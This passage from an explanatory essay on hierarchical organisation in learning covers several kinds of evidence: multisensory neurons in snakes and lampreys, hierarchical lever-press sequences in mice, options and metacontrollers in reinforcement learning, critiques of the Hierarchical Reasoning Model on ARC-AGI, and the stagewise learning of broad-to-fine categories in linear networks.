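Billock, Dougherty and colleagues (2026), in *Multisensory suppressive neurons can implement Bayesian-like nonlinearly weighted sensory combination*, tested two models on recordings from the cortex of ferrets and cats. They studied cells whose response to two senses together falls between their responses to each sense alone, as an average would. If A and B are the responses to each sense alone, the first model, which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger proposed in 1926 for combining the two eyes, predicts a joint response of

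(A² + B²)/(A + B)

With A = 10 and B = 5, this is about 8.3. The second model gives more weight to whichever sense produces less variable responses. This is the best way to combine two independent estimates if their errors follow a bell curve, but the cell would need to track how variable each sense is. Schrödinger's formula fitted better for 35 cells that combined sight and touch and 14 that combined hearing and touch. For seven cells that combined sight and hearing, the difference was too small to matter.

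Averaging doesn't explain the depressed cells in the snake, though it is plausible for cells that respond to both senses. If infrared alone produces no response, then B = 0 and the formula reduces to A, so adding infrared should change nothing. Instead, it greatly reduced the response in these cells, so they must subtract one signal from the other or suppress it in some similar way.

### Applying the tests to a single cell

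Evidence for the organisation condition is easier to get from a cell than from a child, because the child may have remembered an answer. An AND cell can't distinguish heat with light from heat alone unless it receives information from both senses. Newman and Hartline switched one sense on and off while the other stayed on, and the cell's response changed accordingly. This is close to changing one part's output and checking whether the whole uses it.

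Some doubt remains about where the signals are combined, because a cell that responds to heat and light together might receive a signal that another cell has already combined. In the lamprey, Kardamakis and colleagues settled this by showing that both pathways connect directly to the cells they recorded from. The evidence that one action organises the outputs of two others is therefore very good for the lamprey's cells and good, but less direct, for the snake's.

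Only half of the definition condition has been tested. Removing either the light or the heat removes most of an AND cell's response, as the condition requires. The condition also requires that silencing the AND cell leave the separate infrared and visual signals intact. The anatomy makes this likely, since both signals arise earlier in the pathway, but recording from a cell doesn't test it.

Non-arbitrariness is harder to apply. "Heat and light" means the same as "light and heat", so by Commons's rule for counting orders, the two parts form a chain and the AND cell stays at the same order as its parts. An enhanced cell fits the requirement better because the two senses have different roles in it. Swapping the roles would turn an infrared-enhanced visual cell into a visual-enhanced infrared cell, which responds to different things.

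The location of the stimuli also matters. In the lamprey, light strengthened the response to an electrical stimulus only if both came from the same part of space. When the light came from elsewhere, the response to the electrical stimulus fell by about 75% on average in five animals. The parts were the same and each still worked, but arranging them differently reversed the effect. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two senses, the reduction was only about 3%, and they could not explain the difference.

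### Snakes with covered eyes and pits

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced Performance of Prey Targeting in Pit Vipers*, tested whether a similar rearrangement affects hunting. They covered different combinations of the eyes and pits of short-tailed pit vipers, relatives of rattlesnakes, and offered the snakes mice. They ran 20 trials of up to 20 minutes for each combination. Where the table gives two numbers, they are for the two mirror-image versions of the same combination.

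| Covered | Still open | Trials with a strike, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both eyes, both pits | 20 |
| Both eyes | Both pits | 15 |
| Both pits | Both eyes | 15 |
| Eye and pit on the same side | One eye and one pit, same side | 15 and 14 |
| Eye and pit on opposite sides | One eye and one pit, opposite sides | 6 and 7 |
| Both eyes and one pit | One pit | 13 and 9 |

The snakes in the fourth and fifth rows had one working eye and one working pit. They struck in 29 of 40 trials when the eye and pit were on the same side and supplied the same tectum, but in only 13 of 40 when they were on opposite sides and supplied different tecta.

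Snakes with one pit and no eyes struck in 22 of 40 trials, and they struck less often when the eye on the other side was uncovered. Losing the benefit of combined signals can't explain that drop, so the results don't establish that a snake needs cells that receive both senses directly. The two sides of the brain seem to have interfered with each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that inhibition may hold back a strike when the two senses indicate different locations for the prey. This would be useful to a snake that lies in ambush, because a miss usually lets the prey escape. Over 95% of all strikes were successful, so covering the sense organs mainly affected whether the snakes struck and had little effect on their aim.

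A strike does not depend on the AND cells either. With both pits covered, the tectum received no image of the mouse's heat, but the snakes still struck in 15 of 20 trials. Washington State University's *SENSORY* page likewise reports that rattlesnakes can switch between sight and infrared without striking significantly worse. The decision to strike is closer to the behaviour of an OR cell, because either sense is enough, although both together work better.

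### Whether one meeting of two senses is a hierarchy

An AND cell shows what one step of a hierarchy could look like. To find a hierarchy of several levels, one would have to show that later cells use the AND cell's output as part of something else. If combining the outputs of two components were enough to make a hierarchy, nearly every nerve cell would form one with its inputs, and so would every unit in an artificial network with two or more inputs. The word would then no longer distinguish a system that builds complex abilities out of simpler ones from a system that adds two numbers.

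Berson and Hartline (1988), in *A tecto-rotundo-telencephalic pathway in the rattlesnake*, traced a route that carries infrared and visual signals from the tectum through the thalamus to the forebrain, so later cells could process them further. Newman and Hartline's idea about prey would need this further level, since some later cell would have to compare the enhanced cells with the depressed ones. Billock and colleagues call the idea plausible, but its support comes from the responses of tectal cells, not from recording a cell that makes the comparison. One could test such a cell by silencing the depressed cells and checking whether it then responded to a frog as it does to a mouse.

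A burst of spikes in the tectum is an action in the broad sense used here, but it isn't yet behaviour. According to Washington State University, the tectum sends signals directly to areas of the brainstem that prepare movements and indirectly to the spinal cord, so its cells are well placed to influence a strike. In the lamprey the connection is closer, because the cells that combine the two senses also send commands for eye and head movements to the brainstem. For the snake's AND cells, we lack evidence that silencing or stimulating them changes the snake's behaviour.

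### Whether the arrangement is learned

None of this shows that a rattlesnake learns to combine heat and light. Hartline and colleagues inferred from the misaligned maps that the connections form regardless of whether the maps match. This fits the idea that growth sets the connections and experience doesn't correct them, since learning from warm, visible animals should gradually align the maps. But partly successful learning could also leave the maps misaligned, and recordings made at one time aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

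Other animals vary in this respect. Bothe cites evidence that in mice the touch map lines up with the visual map before the animals have any visual experience, probably guided by chemical signals. The sound map, by contrast, adjusts to the visual map.

Rats can learn to respond to a combination that evolution can't have prepared them for. *Cortical Neuroprosthesis Merges Visible and Invisible Light Without Impairing Native Sensory Function* (2017) describes rats with implants that delivered infrared signals to the visual cortex. To get a reward, a rat had to choose the one port out of four where both a visible and an infrared light were on. One of the other ports had only the visible light on, one only the infrared and one neither, so a rat couldn't identify the right port from either kind of light alone. The task requires the animal to compute AND, but a rat could do this by checking one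 light after the other, without any AND cells.

The best evidence that experience shapes the cells themselves comes from cats. In *Visual Experience Is Necessary for the Development of Multisensory Integration* (2004), Mark Wallace, Barry Stein and colleagues raised cats in darkness and recorded from the superior colliculus. Many cells responded to more than one sense but had not learned to combine the inputs. They did not respond more strongly to a combination of senses, as such cells do in normally raised cats.

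Raising a cat in darkness deprives it of all visual experience, so this experiment can't show that joint experience of sight and sound is what matters. In *Early Experience Determines How the Senses Will Interact* (2007), Wallace and Stein exposed cats to flashes and sounds that always occurred at the same time but came from different places. Some of these cats' cells then combined lights and sounds from different places, the way other cats' cells combine lights and sounds from the same place. Both groups had experience of sight and sound, so the difference must come from how the sights and sounds were paired.

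In *Initiating the Development of Multisensory Integration by Manipulating Sensory Experience* (2010), Liping Yu, Benjamin Rowland and Stein repeatedly presented lights and sounds together to cats raised in darkness. The cells began to combine the two, although the cats were under anaesthetic and received no reward. Presenting the lights and sounds separately did not have this effect.

These experiments don't show that responses to single senses have to come before responses to the combination. Researchers identify enhancement by comparing a cell's response to two senses with its response to one, so a cell can be said to show enhancement only if it already responds to at least one of them alone. This is another example of Brainerd's measurement sequence, in a single cell. An AND cell would avoid the problem because it could respond to the combination without ever having responded well to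 light or sound alone.

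## Learned action sequences in mice and in trained agents

Cells in the tectum combine two signals that arrive at the same time, but most learned skills unfold over time. Someone listening to a pianist play a scale can't tell whether she controls it as one unit or as a string of separate notes. To find out whether a learner has grouped single acts into a larger unit, an experimenter has to interfere with one act and see what happens to the rest of the sequence.

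### Lashley's argument from speed

According to an early theory, a sequence of movements is a chain of reflexes, in which the sensation from each movement triggers the next. In *The problem of serial order in behavior* (1951), the American neuropsychologist Karl Lashley argued that fast sequences can't work this way, because a skilled pianist's fingers move too quickly. Suppose it takes a tenth of a second to feel one keystroke and start the next. A reflex chain could then produce at most ten notes a second, so a pianist who plays sixteen must send some commands before she has felt the results of earlier ones.

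This rules out chains that depend on sensation. But a chain can also run inside the brain, with each movement's command directly triggering the next. *Optogenetic editing reveals the hierarchical organization of learned action sequences* (Geddes, Li and Jin, 2018) notes that early chain theories included this possibility. An internal chain could be fast enough for the pianist and still have no levels. Her speed therefore shows that she prepares notes in advance, but not that she groups them.

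Errors give better evidence of whether a sequence is controlled as a chain or as a hierarchy. If each movement triggers the next, losing one movement should stop everything after it. In a hierarchy, a higher controller can start the next group of movements even if the previous group went wrong. This makes the sequence more robust for the same reason that Hora's watches survived interruptions, though it requires several controllers instead of one.

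### Left, left, right, right

Geddes and colleagues trained mice to press two levers in the order left, left, right, right for a food pellet. The mice got no signal showing whether they were pressing correctly. Extra presses didn't matter as long as the four correct ones occurred in a row. Over 28 days, the mice became faster and more consistent.

This task has an order but no hierarchy, like reciting the alphabet. A mouse could learn it as four separate presses or as two pairs and get the pellet either way, so any hierarchy in what it learns must come from the mouse rather than the task.

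The mice learned the fourth press first, then the third, then the first and finally the second. A simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a learner adjusts its behaviour according to rewards, would instead produce the order fourth, third, second, first, because credit for the reward spreads backwards one step at a time. Geddes and colleagues infer that the mice formed the two pairs before joining them, and the review *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* likewise concludes that mice acquired the sequence hierarchically.

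The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker. A mouse can't produce the whole sequence without producing both pairs, so the pairs can't come later than the whole, which makes this another of Brainerd's measurement sequences. If the mice had learned the left pair as a unit, they should also have learned its two presses together, but they learned the first before the second. The order could simply mean that the ends of a sequence are easier to learn than the middle.

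### Changing a sequence while it runs

The researchers then looked for control above the level of single presses in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select and learn actions. Nerve cells need NMDA receptors to strengthen many of their connections, and five mice that lacked these receptors in the striatum did not improve in four weeks of training. Two kinds of neuron carry signals out of the striatum, along the direct and indirect pathways. More than half of the direct-pathway neurons related to the task changed their activity at the start or end of a sequence. Neurons active only between the left presses and the right presses made up 31% of the indirect-pathway neurons but only 6% of the direct-pathway ones.

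Such recordings can't rule out a chain, because a neuron that fires between left and right could just as well be one link in it. Geddes and colleagues therefore made one kind of neuron at a time sensitive to light, and used implanted optical fibres to switch these neurons on for half a second at a chosen point. They did this on a random half of the trials and compared those trials with the rest.

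| When the light came on | Direct-pathway neurons | Indirect-pathway neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first press | The sequence started late but was otherwise intact | The left presses largely disappeared, and the right presses followed as usual |
| After the first left press | Often one extra left press, then fewer right presses | The next left press largely disappeared, and the right presses followed as usual |
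| After the second left press | Often one extra left press, then fewer right presses | No clear effect |
| After the first right press | No clear effect | The mouse stopped pressing and went to look for food |
| After the second right press | One extra right press | No clear effect |

The light could only switch neurons on, so the researchers used a toxin to kill either direct-pathway or indirect-pathway neurons in trained mice. Mice that lost direct-pathway neurons had trouble starting the sequence, and their efficiency fell to that of untrained mice. Mice that lost indirect-pathway neurons usually started correctly but switched from left to right less often.

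### A chain, a clock or a hierarchy

The simplest chain can't explain these results, because removing a left press should have prevented the right presses too. An internal clock is a better alternative explanation. The brain might step through four states at a fixed pace, whether or not each press happens, and the light might only suppress the presses while it is on. The mouse would then miss a left press but still press right at the usual time.

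To test this, Geddes and colleagues trained twelve other mice to make three left presses followed by three right ones. When a light pulse lasting only a tenth of a second followed the first left press, the mice skipped the remaining left presses, including ones due well after the pulse ended. When the light stayed on for five seconds, long enough for a whole sequence, the mice still skipped the remaining left presses and made the right ones after the light went off. If an internal clock had timed the presses, the time for the right presses would have passed by then, and if the light had only paused a chain of presses, the mice would have resumed with a left press. The left presses therefore seem to form a group that the mouse can abandon as a whole.

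The claim that the number of right presses stayed the same is slightly too strong. The change just missed statistical significance both when the light came on before the first press (P = 0.059, six mice) and in the longer sequence (P = 0.063, twelve mice).

There is also some evidence that the mice controlled the sequence as a whole. When direct-pathway stimulation added a left press, the mice made fewer right presses, and the total stayed about the same. This is close to the test for the organisation condition, since the researchers changed the output of one part and the rest adjusted. But when indirect-pathway stimulation removed a left press, the mice did not add a right one. If they were controlling the number of presses, they should have compensated in both cases. They might instead have controlled the duration of the whole sequence. A time limit could explain both results if an extra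 left press delayed the right presses and reduced the time for them.

The mice also meet the definition condition fairly well. Killing indirect-pathway neurons mainly damaged the connection between the groups and left the mice able to press both levers. Non-arbitrariness is harder to judge. The order matters to the mouse only because the researchers reward no other, and they didn't rearrange the groups. One could test this by retraining a mouse on right, right, left, left and seeing whether it learns this faster than a sequence that breaks up the old pairs.

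The layout of the levers may also explain why the mice formed these groups and not others. All the presses in a group were on one lever, so the mouse had to move exactly where one group ended and the next began. Geddes and colleagues give good reasons to think that the switching neurons don't simply make the mouse walk, though, since activating indirect-pathway neurons usually slows mice down. The striatum is also involved in behaviour other than lever pressing. Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2018) found that it assembles the spontaneous behaviour of mice from movements lasting less than a second.

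### A brain with few levels

*How deep is the brain?* (Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru, 2023) argues against relying on a picture that assigns each level of an action to a level of the brain, with the plan in a high area and single movements in lower ones. Cortical areas do form a rough hierarchy, in which some respond to edges and others to shapes or faces. But areas at every level also connect directly to structures below the cortex, including the striatum. These structures receive the output of the whole cortex as if it were one large layer.

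The main example is the control of eye movements. In the classical account, signals pass from the primary visual cortex to the parietal cortex and then to the frontal eye field. But all three areas exchange signals directly with the thalamus and send output directly to the superior colliculus, the mammalian counterpart of the snake's tectum. A lower area can therefore influence an eye movement without going through a higher one. In one cited mouse experiment, learning to blink at a visual signal required neurons that run from the primary visual cortex straight to the brainstem.

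The anatomy shows that these shortcuts exist, but not how much the brain relies on them. Suzuki and colleagues accept that the cortex uses its hierarchy, and present the "shallow brain" as a hypothesis about an additional process. Whether a brain counts as shallow also depends on the choice of unit. A column of human cortex has about 10,000 cells and arguably a small hierarchy of its own, and researchers have needed artificial networks of five to eight layers to imitate a single cortical neuron. As Simon pointed out, the choice of a hierarchy's lowest level is somewhat arbitrary.

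The argument doesn't contradict the mouse results. Geddes and colleagues found neurons related to the whole sequence, the switch and the single press in the same brain structure. An action can therefore have levels of control without a matching hierarchy of brain areas, and finding such a hierarchy wouldn't show that an action has levels.

Suzuki and colleagues also predict that the mechanism changes with practice. At first, several cortical areas work out a response slowly, and later the neurons that project out of the cortex take over and produce it faster. If so, an animal could learn a skill through a hierarchy and then perform it without one, as Lo did when he began to recall 8 × 4.

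### Options in reinforcement learning

Researchers who build artificial agents have a precise term for a unit above the single act. An option is a small routine with three parts:

- an initiation set I, the situations in which the agent may start it;
- a policy π, the rule for choosing each action while it runs;
- a termination condition β, the probability of stopping in each situation.

The mice's left presses could be an option that starts when the mouse leaves the food tray, follows the policy "press left" and stops after two presses. Activating indirect-pathway neurons would then be like setting β to 1 too early.

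Options can make it much easier to find a reward. Suppose a robot on a grid has to visit a red, a blue, a green and a yellow square in that order, and gets a reward only at the end. Each square is five moves from the one before, with one shortest route, and each move can go in four directions. A robot that moves at random takes the right 20 moves with probability (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Now suppose the robot has four options, one for each colour. "Go to red" can start anywhere, moves the robot closer to the red square and stops when the robot arrives. If the robot chooses among the options at random, it gets the order right with probability (1/4)⁴, or one in 256.

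The improvement depends on having suitable options. If the reward were halfway between two squares, a robot that could only choose colours might never stop there. A programmer supplied the options in this example. An agent that had to discover its own would need to learn both the routines and when to use them.

### Why learned options collapse

Earlier methods that train everything together and let the reward determine which options emerge often end up with useless options, according to *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025). The options may shrink until each lasts a single step, or one option may run for the whole task.

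Options get shorter during training because being free to choose again never lowers the reward an agent can expect. Let Q(s, o) be the reward the agent expects if it continues with option o in situation s, and let V(s) be the highest such value among all its options. V(s) is therefore never less than Q(s, o). A common training rule raises the probability of stopping in proportion to V(s) − Q(s, o), so it can never lower that probability. If the agent estimates a reward of 9.9 for continuing and 10 for switching, it becomes more likely to stop, even if the difference is only an error in its estimates. After enough such updates, it chooses again at nearly every step.

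The other collapse happens when one option's policy is flexible enough to solve the whole task. Once that option is slightly better than the rest, the agent chooses it more often, so it gets more practice and improves further. The others stay poor because the agent rarely tries them.

Neither outcome necessarily reduces the agent's reward. A policy that decides at every step can be as good as one with well-chosen options, so rewarding the agent only for solving the task gives it no reason to form units. Designers can add a penalty for each switch. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent in the example would continue, because switching gains only 0.1. But the size of the penalty then partly determines how long the options last, so the designer has built in some of the structure the agent was supposed to discover.

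### Units that emerge in a trained network

Kobayashi and colleagues at Google instead trained networks only to predict behaviour, then looked for longer units inside them. The training data came from agents that visited coloured places in a given order, either by moving on a grid or by controlling each joint of a simulated four-legged robot. The networks learned to predict the next action (and, with some weight, the next observation) from the previous ones. The data did not label the place an agent was heading for.

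The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the current destination from the grid network's internal activity. The probes became more accurate as an agent's route revealed its destination. This shows that the network contained the information, but not that it used it. To test for use, the researchers changed the activity. For each destination they trained a controller, a table of numbers U that alters the activity e halfway through the network:

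e ← e + Ue

When the researchers switched on a controller, the network headed for the corresponding place. By switching controllers in the right order, they got it to complete longer sequences, in combinations that had not occurred in training. Controllers worked best near the middle of the network, although the probes could still read the destination near the end. The layers where information is easiest to read therefore need not be the ones where changing it has the most effect.

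In these tests, the researchers still chose the controllers by hand. They next trained a second network, the metacontroller, to do this without labels. At each step it proposes a new code z̃, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines how far the new code replaces the old one:

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_(t−1)

If the old code is 2 and the proposal is 10, β = 0.05 gives 2.4 and β = 0.95 gives 9.6. The code determines the controller, so the robot keeps the same destination while β stays near 0. After training, β was almost always close to 0 or 1, and it rose to 1 when the destination changed. Training did not explicitly penalize switching, but it limited how much information the codes could carry.

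These results depended on freezing the first network. When both networks trained together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start. That is, it collapsed into using one option for everything, probably because a first network that is still training can learn to do the task without further instructions.

Finally, the researchers gave the system new tasks that rewarded it only for finishing the whole sequence. The pretrained network would succeed about once in a million attempts by choosing single actions, and a standard reinforcement-learning method failed to improve it. Reinforcement learning reached a high success rate when it chose codes instead of single actions. This approach failed when the metacontroller had to switch at every step or when the two networks had been trained together.

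The higher level was partly learned. The researchers built in a second network that could hold an instruction over time, and the demonstrations already consisted of trips to coloured places. The system learned what the instructions were and when to change them. It also does well on the tests. Changing a controller changes the destination, as the organisation condition requires, and the controllers must be in the right order to complete a task. When the higher level is removed, the first network can still produce the movements it learned. But by design, the metacontroller can produce movement only through the first network.

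These experiments suggest that the order of learning matters, since learning the movements first worked and learning everything together didn't. But in the reward experiments, the joint version both skipped the separate first phase and left the first network free to change while the metacontroller trained, so its failure can't be attributed to order alone. Separating the two would require training the first network in advance and then leaving it free to change while the metacontroller trains. If that also failed, protecting the lower skill would matter as well as learning it early. Kobayashi and colleagues also caution that the tasks were small and controlled.

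### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a network that the company Sapient Intelligence designed with two levels, a slow module for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation. They cite the hierarchy of brain areas as their inspiration, though Suzuki and colleagues consider that hierarchy overemphasised.

Both modules keep a running state, z_H for the slow one and z_L for the fast one. The fast module updates at every step, using its own state, the slow module's state and the puzzle. The slow module updates once every T steps, using its own state and the fast module's latest result. If T = 2 and there are two cycles, the fast module updates four times and the slow one twice. The network then reads its answer from the slow module's state. An outer loop can run the procedure again, starting from where it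 stopped.

The model has 27 million parameters, which is small for 2025, and scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Wang and colleagues also report nearly perfect results on hard Sudoku puzzles. In support of the hierarchy, they show that the slow module's state settles gradually while the fast module's state settles and restarts in every cycle. But the update schedule would tend to produce this pattern whatever the modules were doing, so this pattern isn't evidence that one module plans and the other works out details.

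ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the design in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for its size. When the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, the transformer came within about five percentage points of the original without any tuning. The two did equally well with a single pass through the outer loop. The two-module design had a small advantage with more passes, but it also used more computation.

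The outer loop mattered much more. A second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. Even when limited to a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. Repeated passes improve the answer, but they don't create levels by themselves.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached a similar conclusion by removing the slow module and doubling the fast one from four layers to eight. The eight-layer version did as well or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. The later Tiny Recursive Model, which builds on the same work, uses a single network with about 7 million parameters. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

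These experiments show that a model can score well without two modules, but they can't rule out that the original model uses both of its modules, because the researchers trained a new network each time, and a new network can find another way to solve the puzzles. Ablation in a trained model would be a different test, but it would need care because the model reads its answer from the slow module and couldn't answer without it. A better test of the organisation condition would be to transfer the slow module's state from one puzzle to another partway through and check whether the fast module starts working on the first puzzle's solution.

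The scores are also weaker evidence of reasoning than they seem. When the model solves a puzzle, it receives one grid and an identification number but not the example pairs, so it must have learned during training which rule belongs to that number. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the smaller model got nothing right when given a blank or random number. This means that these models learn the rules for particular puzzles in training instead of working them out when they solve the puzzles. It doesn't prove that the smaller model memorised answers, since a person given a grid without any examples couldn't infer the rule either.

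Later work has examined the original model's internal states. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reading information out of these states shows what they represent, not how the model solves a puzzle. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that a puzzle can have several fixed points, states that further updates leave unchanged, and that some correspond to wrong solutions. The model tends to stay at the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one nearest its starting point. When that solution is wrong, the slow module does not detect the error and redirect the search, as a planner supervising the search should.

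## Learning broad categories before fine ones

The hierarchies in earlier sections were made of parts, such as the additions or lever presses within a larger action, but a category hierarchy is made of kinds. Infants seem to learn broad categories first, and can tell animals from vehicles before they can tell dogs from horses. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed that a very simple network also learns broad categories first. It learns in stages, although each change to its weights is small and nobody tells it what the categories are. Their exact solution to the network's equations shows where the stages come from.

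### Four living things and their properties

The network receives an item and has to predict its properties. This table slightly expands their example, and a 1 means that the item has the property.

| Item | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
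| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The table doesn't include the categories "animal" and "plant", but the items that move differ from the items with roots in several ways. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits the table into separate distinctions and gives each a strength, called its singular value.

The strength of the distinction between animals and plants is its singular value, which we can calculate by giving each animal a score of ½ and each plant a score of −½. For each property, we add up the scores of the items that have it. The totals are 0 for growing, 1 for moving, −1 for roots, ½ each for flying and swimming, and −½ each for bark and petals. The squares of these totals add up to 3, so the singular value is √3, or about 1.73.

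For the distinction between canary and salmon, the scores are 1/√2 and −1/√2, with 0 for the plants. (The squares of the scores always add up to 1, which makes the distinctions comparable.) Only flying and swimming contribute to this distinction, and its singular value is 1, the same as for oak and rose. The decomposition has one more component, which gives all four items the same score and represents what they have in common. Its singular value is √7, or about 2.65. The distinction between animals and plants is stronger than the finer ones because it involves more items and more properties.

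### Why the network learns in stages

The network has one hidden layer, and its units are linear, meaning they pass on the weighted sum of their inputs without applying a function f to it. Two layers of linear units can't compute anything that one layer couldn't, but the hidden layer does change how the network learns.

Let s be the strength of a distinction in the data and a the strength the network has learned so far. The signal passes through two sets of weights, so a is a product of two factors. If both factors equal w, then a = w². Gradient descent changes each factor in proportion to the other factor and to the remaining error, s − a. While both are tiny, both therefore change slowly. The strength follows the equation

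τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that is longer when the learning steps are smaller. If the strength starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ))

This is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half of s at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). A network without a hidden layer has only one set of weights, so there is no product of weights. The equation is then τ · db/dt = s − b, and learning is fastest at the start. The table compares the two networks for strengths of 4, 2 and 1, with a₀ = 0.001 in the network with a hidden layer and b starting near zero in the one without.

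| Strength in the data | Time to half strength with a hidden layer | Time to half strength without one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 τ | 0.69 τ |
| 2 | 1.90 τ | 0.69 τ |
| 1 | 3.45 τ | 0.69 τ |

With a hidden layer, the strongest distinction goes from 10% to 90% of its final strength between 0.76 τ and 1.31 τ, and the next one reaches 10% only at 1.35 τ. The summed squared error drops from about 21 to roughly 5, then 1, then 0, falling more slowly between these drops. During the slower periods, the weaker distinctions are growing exponentially but are still too small to affect the predictions much. The network is therefore a counterexample to Leite's argument that continuous learning can't produce discontinuous development.

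The formula assumes linear units, small learning steps, small random starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, which give the network no initial information about which items are alike. It also assumes that, early in training, the distinctions inside the network align with those in the data. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which extends this kind of analysis to nonlinear networks, reports that the formula matched the training of a linear network on hierarchical data almost exactly.

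The same data can produce clear stages or almost none, depending on the starting weights. If every strength starts at 0.1, the three distinctions reach half strength at 0.46, 0.74 and 1.10 τ, and their transitions overlap heavily. If every strength starts at a millionth, the times are 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91 τ, so the stages are further apart.

### Salmon that fly

A network that has learned the broad distinctions but not the fine ones makes predictable mistakes. The next table shows how strongly a network predicts flying if it learns the distinctions in the first table strictly one at a time.

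| What the network has learned | Canary flies | Salmon flies | Oak flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What all four have in common | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animals versus plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Also canary versus salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One of the four items flies, so the network first predicts 0.25 for all of them. Once it distinguishes animals from plants, it predicts 0.5 for both animals, because one of the two flies. The prediction for the salmon gets worse before it gets better, although no salmon in the training data flies. Training reduces the total error over all items and properties, so a change that helps overall can make one prediction worse.

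Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with young children's belief that worms have bones, which children can't have learned from direct experience. They also prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes these temporary errors, because each of its predictions moves steadily towards the right value.

### What infants distinguish first

Rogers and McClelland, in *A Parallel Distributed Processing approach to semantic cognition*, try to explain why infants can treat things as similar when they don't look alike, and why they learn broad categories before finer ones. Some of the evidence comes from watching which toys infants touch one after another. In studies by Jean Mandler and Patricia Bauer, described in *Biological Motion Primes the Animate/Inanimate Distinction in Infancy*, 18-month-olds distinguished animals from vehicles but not dogs from horses or cars from motorcycles. By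 30 months, children could make the finer distinctions too.

Much younger infants show a similar order when researchers measure what they look at. According to the review *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood*, two-month-olds who had seen pictures of various mammals treated new mammals as familiar and furniture as new. Other two-month-olds, who had seen pictures of cats, did not form a category that excluded other animals.

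After seeing a series of cat photographs, infants of three or four months treat a dog as new. Rogers and McClelland explain that success at this age depends heavily on which pictures are shown, so it may reflect what infants notice during the experiment rather than what they already know about cats. If so, the claim that broad categories come first applies to stored knowledge, and infants can see finer differences before they know what those differences mean.

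It is also unclear what infants use to make the broad distinctions. David Rakison and his colleagues gave 12-month-olds hybrid toys, such as cows with wheels and trucks with animal legs. The infants treated the cows like vehicles and the trucks like animals, so they may have been attending to legs and wheels rather than to what kind of thing each toy was. But Sabina Pauen found that 11-month-olds distinguished toy animals from toy furniture even when both had similar legs and the animals' eyes were identical to the furniture's knobs.

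Rogers and McClelland suggest that a property such as having legs becomes important to infants because it varies together with many others, such as moving in a certain way. A singular value measures this kind of covariation. Rogers and McClelland don't claim to have ruled out other explanations, such as an inborn tendency to notice large moving parts.

Children's first words seem to contradict the broad-to-fine order. *The Categorization of Objects With Uniform Texture at Superordinate and Living/Non-living Levels* describes research by Eleanor Rosch and colleagues in which children over three tended to learn middle-level words such as "car" before broader ones such as "vehicle" or narrower ones such as "Beetle". Saxe and colleagues reply that naming tests involve older children, so both findings may be correct. But they acknowledge that people often learn the middle level first even in experiments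 that use artificial categories and control how often each item appears.

Their theory can also produce this result. If the categories at the middle level differ enough from one another, that level has the largest singular values. This makes the theory more flexible but harder to test, because it can produce either order, depending on the properties. To predict which categories a child will learn first, researchers would have to measure the properties of the things around the child beforehand. In a simulation, the modeller chooses the properties, much as modellers arranged for networks to learn about weight before distance on the balance scale.

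Infants could pass tests of broad distinctions before fine ones even if they learned like the network without a hidden layer, so a clear order from broad to fine would not show that they learn like the network with one. Suppose an infant passes a test as soon as the relevant distinction reaches a strength of 0.5. Without a hidden layer, distinctions of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach 0.5 at 0.13, 0.29 and 0.69 τ. False beliefs that appear and then disappear in the same child would be more informative, since only the network with a hidden layer produces them.

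### When a training example helps and when it harms

If a network learns different distinctions at different times, the effect of a training example should depend on when the network sees it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a hierarchical dataset from Saxe and colleagues with items such as dog, cat, sparrow and pine. They measured the influence of one example on another, meaning how the network's loss on the second would change if the first were given slightly more weight in training.

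While the network was learning to distinguish animals from plants, giving more weight to the dog helped it learn about the sparrow. Later, when it was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, the same change worsened its predictions about the sparrow. The first table suggests why. The network first learns from an extra canary that animals move, which is also true of salmon. Once it has learned this, the main thing left to learn from the canary is that canaries fly, which isn't true of salmon.

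The influence also peaked around the time that the network began to learn each new distinction. Lee and colleagues had predicted such peaks by imagining a collection of possible networks, a fraction p of which have already made the transition. If the transition lowers the loss on one example by D₁ and the loss on another by D₂, the losses vary together across the collection by an extra amount:

p(1 − p) × D₁ × D₂

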